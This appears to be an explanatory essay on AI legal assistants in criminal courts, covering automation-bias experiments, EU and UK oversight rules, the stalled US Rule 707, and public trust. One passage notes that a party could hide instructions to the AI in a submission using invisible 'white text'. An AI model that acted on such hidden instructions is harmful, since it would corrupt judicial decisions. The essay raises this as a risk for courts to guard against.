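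The UK government has announced that AI legal assistants will support Crown Court judges. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle warns that a model doing "research and case analysis" shapes people's decisions even if it decides nothing itself. Mock jurors could read the statements and compare them with the AI's conclusion, but a judge who has read only a model's summary can't make that comparison.

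## What do the findings imply for the use of AI in judicial decisions?

Laws that allow AI to assist a court usually rely on a person who can overrule it. The mock jurors could replace the AI's assessment with their own, and most did so when it was wrong, but its mistakes still made them less accurate. These experiments suggest that the power to overrule an AI, though perhaps necessary, is not a sufficient safeguard.

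### Rules for judges who use AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules on human oversight. Its high-risk category includes systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A system that assesses guilt for a judge would fit that description, while software that only anonymises judgments would not. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

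Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness of automation bias addresses only part of the problem in the mock-jury experiments, where few people adopted the AI's wrong answer but many ended up at "medium". Article 14 also doesn't specify whether the overseer should judge the case before seeing the output.

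These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems for courts, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The Act exempts some systems that only improve or check work a person has already finished, as long as they don't materially influence the decision. An AI that gives its opinion on guilt after the judge has decided should probably count as high-risk too, because a second opinion is useless unless it can change the verdict.

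Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents, because AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Reading the documents would help a judge who might otherwise read only a model's summary, but it would not prevent the effect that Agudo and colleagues found, since their participants had also read the witness statements.

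The guidance also advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. That reason will weaken as models improve, but the duty to read the evidence doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Reading the evidence also offers some protection against "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. If a party uses it to hide instructions to the AI in a submission, a judge who has read the evidence may notice that the AI's conclusion doesn't fit the evidence.

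### Rules for AI as evidence

A prosecutor or defence lawyer might also offer an AI's output as evidence. In American federal courts, an expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, the reliability standard for expert testimony. The standard is less clear when a party offers the output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 version, the party offering the output would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. That would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side would also have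 to get reasonable notice.

A bare AI judgment of "high probability of guilt" would probably fail this test, because it may add nothing to the testimony and courts can rarely check whether it is right. Software that compares a defendant's DNA with a sample from the crime scene has a better chance of passing, since laboratories can test it on samples whose sources they know, and it gives jurors information they could not work out themselves.

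The committee's draft note acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine an AI and suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Mock-jury experiments would be a good way to test such an instruction. It may have too little effect, because in the lie-detection experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was changed their reliance on it far less than it should have.

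The proposal has stalled. Some commentators told the committee that there was not yet a problem to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether a rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

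Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not cover most risk tools that American courts use, because the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply to bail and sentencing hearings.

### What Agudo and colleagues recommend

Agudo and colleagues argue that supervising an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, so people should decide first and the AI should then warn them of possible mistakes. They recommend that an outside auditor or a committee make the final decision when the person and the AI disagree. The experiments tested only one of their recommendations, the order of judgment.

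| Recommendation | Tested in the two experiments? | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the AI's assessment | Yes | It protected first judgments, but there was little sign that it protected final ones |
| The AI gives a second opinion and warns of human mistakes | No; the judgment-first group saw the AI second, but had to confirm or modify its assessment | Mixed results in teaching and face matching |
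| A third party resolves disagreements | No | None from the experiments on guilt |
| Reviewers know the system's error rate | No; participants received no error rate | People adjusted too little in lie detection and hardly at all in the face experiment |
| Reviewers have the skills, time and incentives to disagree | No | Money at stake helped a little in the film experiments |
| Audits test people together with the system | No | The Dane County bail trial shows that courts can do this |

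The third party is the most important untested part of the proposal. In Experiment 1, people who had judged accurately on their own often gave up the right answer after the AI contradicted them. Under the proposal, their first judgment would stay on record and the third party would settle the disagreement.

When an official changes a rating made by RisCanvi, someone else has to validate the change, as Agudo and colleagues mention. Officials can avoid this check by agreeing with the program, which may encourage them to agree. If they had to record their own rating before seeing the program's, they could no longer hide a disagreement by confirming the program's rating.

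A rough calculation shows how good the third party would have to be. Suppose that an official is right in 82 percent of cases, the estimate for people judging alone in Experiment 2, and that the AI is right in two thirds. If there are only two possible answers and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in

$$0.82 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.18 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.39$$

or 39 percent of cases. The official is right in about 70 percent of these disagreements. A third party who always sided with her would therefore also be right 70 percent of the time, and the whole arrangement would achieve nothing. A third party who was right in 82 percent of the disagreements would raise overall accuracy from 82 to 87 percent. That may be optimistic, since disputed cases are likely to be harder than average.

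The official and the AI would both be wrong in another 6 percent of cases, or more if they tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody would review those cases.

Reviewing 39 percent of cases would also be expensive. A court could limit reviews to cases where the official would convict and the AI points to innocence. If half the defendants were guilty, this would halve the number of reviews and still flag two thirds of the wrongful convictions. It would also fit the principle in criminal law that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The third party should probably see the two opinions without knowing which came from the AI, because otherwise the AI might influence her too.

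The recommendation to tell reviewers the AI's error rate is sensible but hard to follow for guilt assessments, because their error rate is generally unknown. An audit could partly address this by giving officials invented case files with planted AI mistakes, much as the mock-jury experiments do, and measuring how many they correct. This would show how officials handle known errors, but not how often the system makes errors in real cases.

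### The case for using AI anyway

Judges also make mistakes and are inconsistent without AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge, even though the cases were randomly assigned.

They also describe a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). Judges released defendants with a predicted 75 percent risk of misconduct, mainly missing court, nearly as often as defendants with a 48 percent risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of minor offenses and treating safer people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In simulations, following an algorithm reduced misconduct by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing misconduct. It could also reduce racial disparities at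 the same time.

A model trained only to predict the judges' own decisions did better than the judges, which is the best evidence for the value of consistency. It had learned their usual policy, mistakes included, but presumably applied it the same way regardless of distractions in a particular case.

These gains come from simulations in which the algorithm decides. When a tool only advises, judges can ignore it, and in the Dane County trial the tool's advice had no detectable effect on their mistakes. To get the simulated gains, judges would have to defer to the algorithm more, but the legal safeguard depends on their willingness to overrule it. Using an algorithm selectively might be a compromise. In the same bail data, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where these judges made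 such mistakes improved the results, while the effect of letting it make all their decisions depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

An AI tool's consistency can also be a drawback. If the tool misjudges one type of defendant, it can misjudge all defendants of that type in the same way, whereas different judges' mistakes may partly cancel out.

The argument is much weaker for guilt, because no later outcome shows whether an assessment was right. An algorithm that learns from past verdicts may become good at predicting convictions without becoming good at identifying guilty people.

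### What each side needs to show

Supporters of an AI tool need to show that people decide better with it than without it, not only that the tool itself is accurate. With the easy files in Experiment 2, for example, an AI shown first would have had to be right in about 78 percent of cases for people to do as well with it as without it. Supporters should also count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, since a tool could reduce total errors while increasing the worse kind.

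Those who rely on human review need to show that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Let *m* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Review improves on the AI alone only if

$$(1-m)\,c > m\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{s} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

| AI is right in | Reviewer must be this many times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer |
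|---|---|
| 67% of cases | 2 |
| 90% of cases | 9 |
| 95% of cases | 19 |

In Experiment 1, the AI-first group judged correctly in 37 percent of the cases the AI got wrong and incorrectly in about 21 percent of those it got right. They were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to disagree with the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, slightly below the 2 times they needed to match its accuracy. With a more accurate AI, reviewers would have to be far more selective about when to overrule it.

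Human reviewers may be worth having even if they don't improve accuracy. Agudo and colleagues note that judicial decisions must also be fair, ethical and open to correction, and they doubt that automated systems are appropriate where so many criteria matter. A defendant may also be entitled to an answer from someone who is accountable for the decision. But reviewers need real influence over the decision, because without it, Agudo and colleagues warn, they mainly serve as people to blame when the system fails.

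### Public trust is a poor test of oversight

People seem to find human review of an algorithm's recommendation reassuring even when the reviewer does very little. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People generally see mach decisions as less fair than those of human judges. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

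Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. If people don't distinguish careful review from a quick signature, courts will gain little public trust by paying for careful review.

Explanations can also increase trust without making a decision any better. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and others no explanation. The November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives average answers on seven-point scales:

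| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected. That is a good reason to give them, and trust was still only moderate afterwards. But appeals are one way courts discover mistakes. If an explanation discourages appeals against wrong rulings as much as against right ones, more mistakes will stand. An experiment could test this by giving some participants an explanation with an error they could find, and measuring whether they are more likely to appeal.

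### Challenging the software in court

An appeal or a cross-examination is useful only if the defence can find out what went wrong. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviews covered software that the government uses to help convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

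The interviewees said that developers' and users' policies limited what defenders could learn about how a program had been tested and used, and that judges and jurors tended to accept its results uncritically. They also said that defenders relied heavily on outside experts but had trouble finding any available and willing to help, and that defenders' offices often couldn't afford to hire their own.

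Several interviewees said that when a judge let them examine a program rigorously, the prosecutor or the software company withdrew the evidence. This may help the defendant in that case, but nobody finds out in court whether the program is reliable, and prosecutors can still use it against someone else.

Few public defenders have time for such a fight. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost 75 percent of county-based offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload, and a 2019 report that, until shortly before then, some defenders in New Orleans had about seven minutes per client. The interviews cover only the defense side and don't show how often each problem occurs. Still, they give reason to doubt that the adversarial process will expose an AI's mistakes if the human reviewer misses them.

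An AI assessment of guilt could be even harder to challenge than the output of forensic software. With a DNA program, a defence expert can question particular choices, such as the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, but if an AI gives only a label, the expert has no such choices to question. To challenge the assessment, the defence also has to know that the court used an AI. In England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a defendant may never learn that an AI contributed to it.
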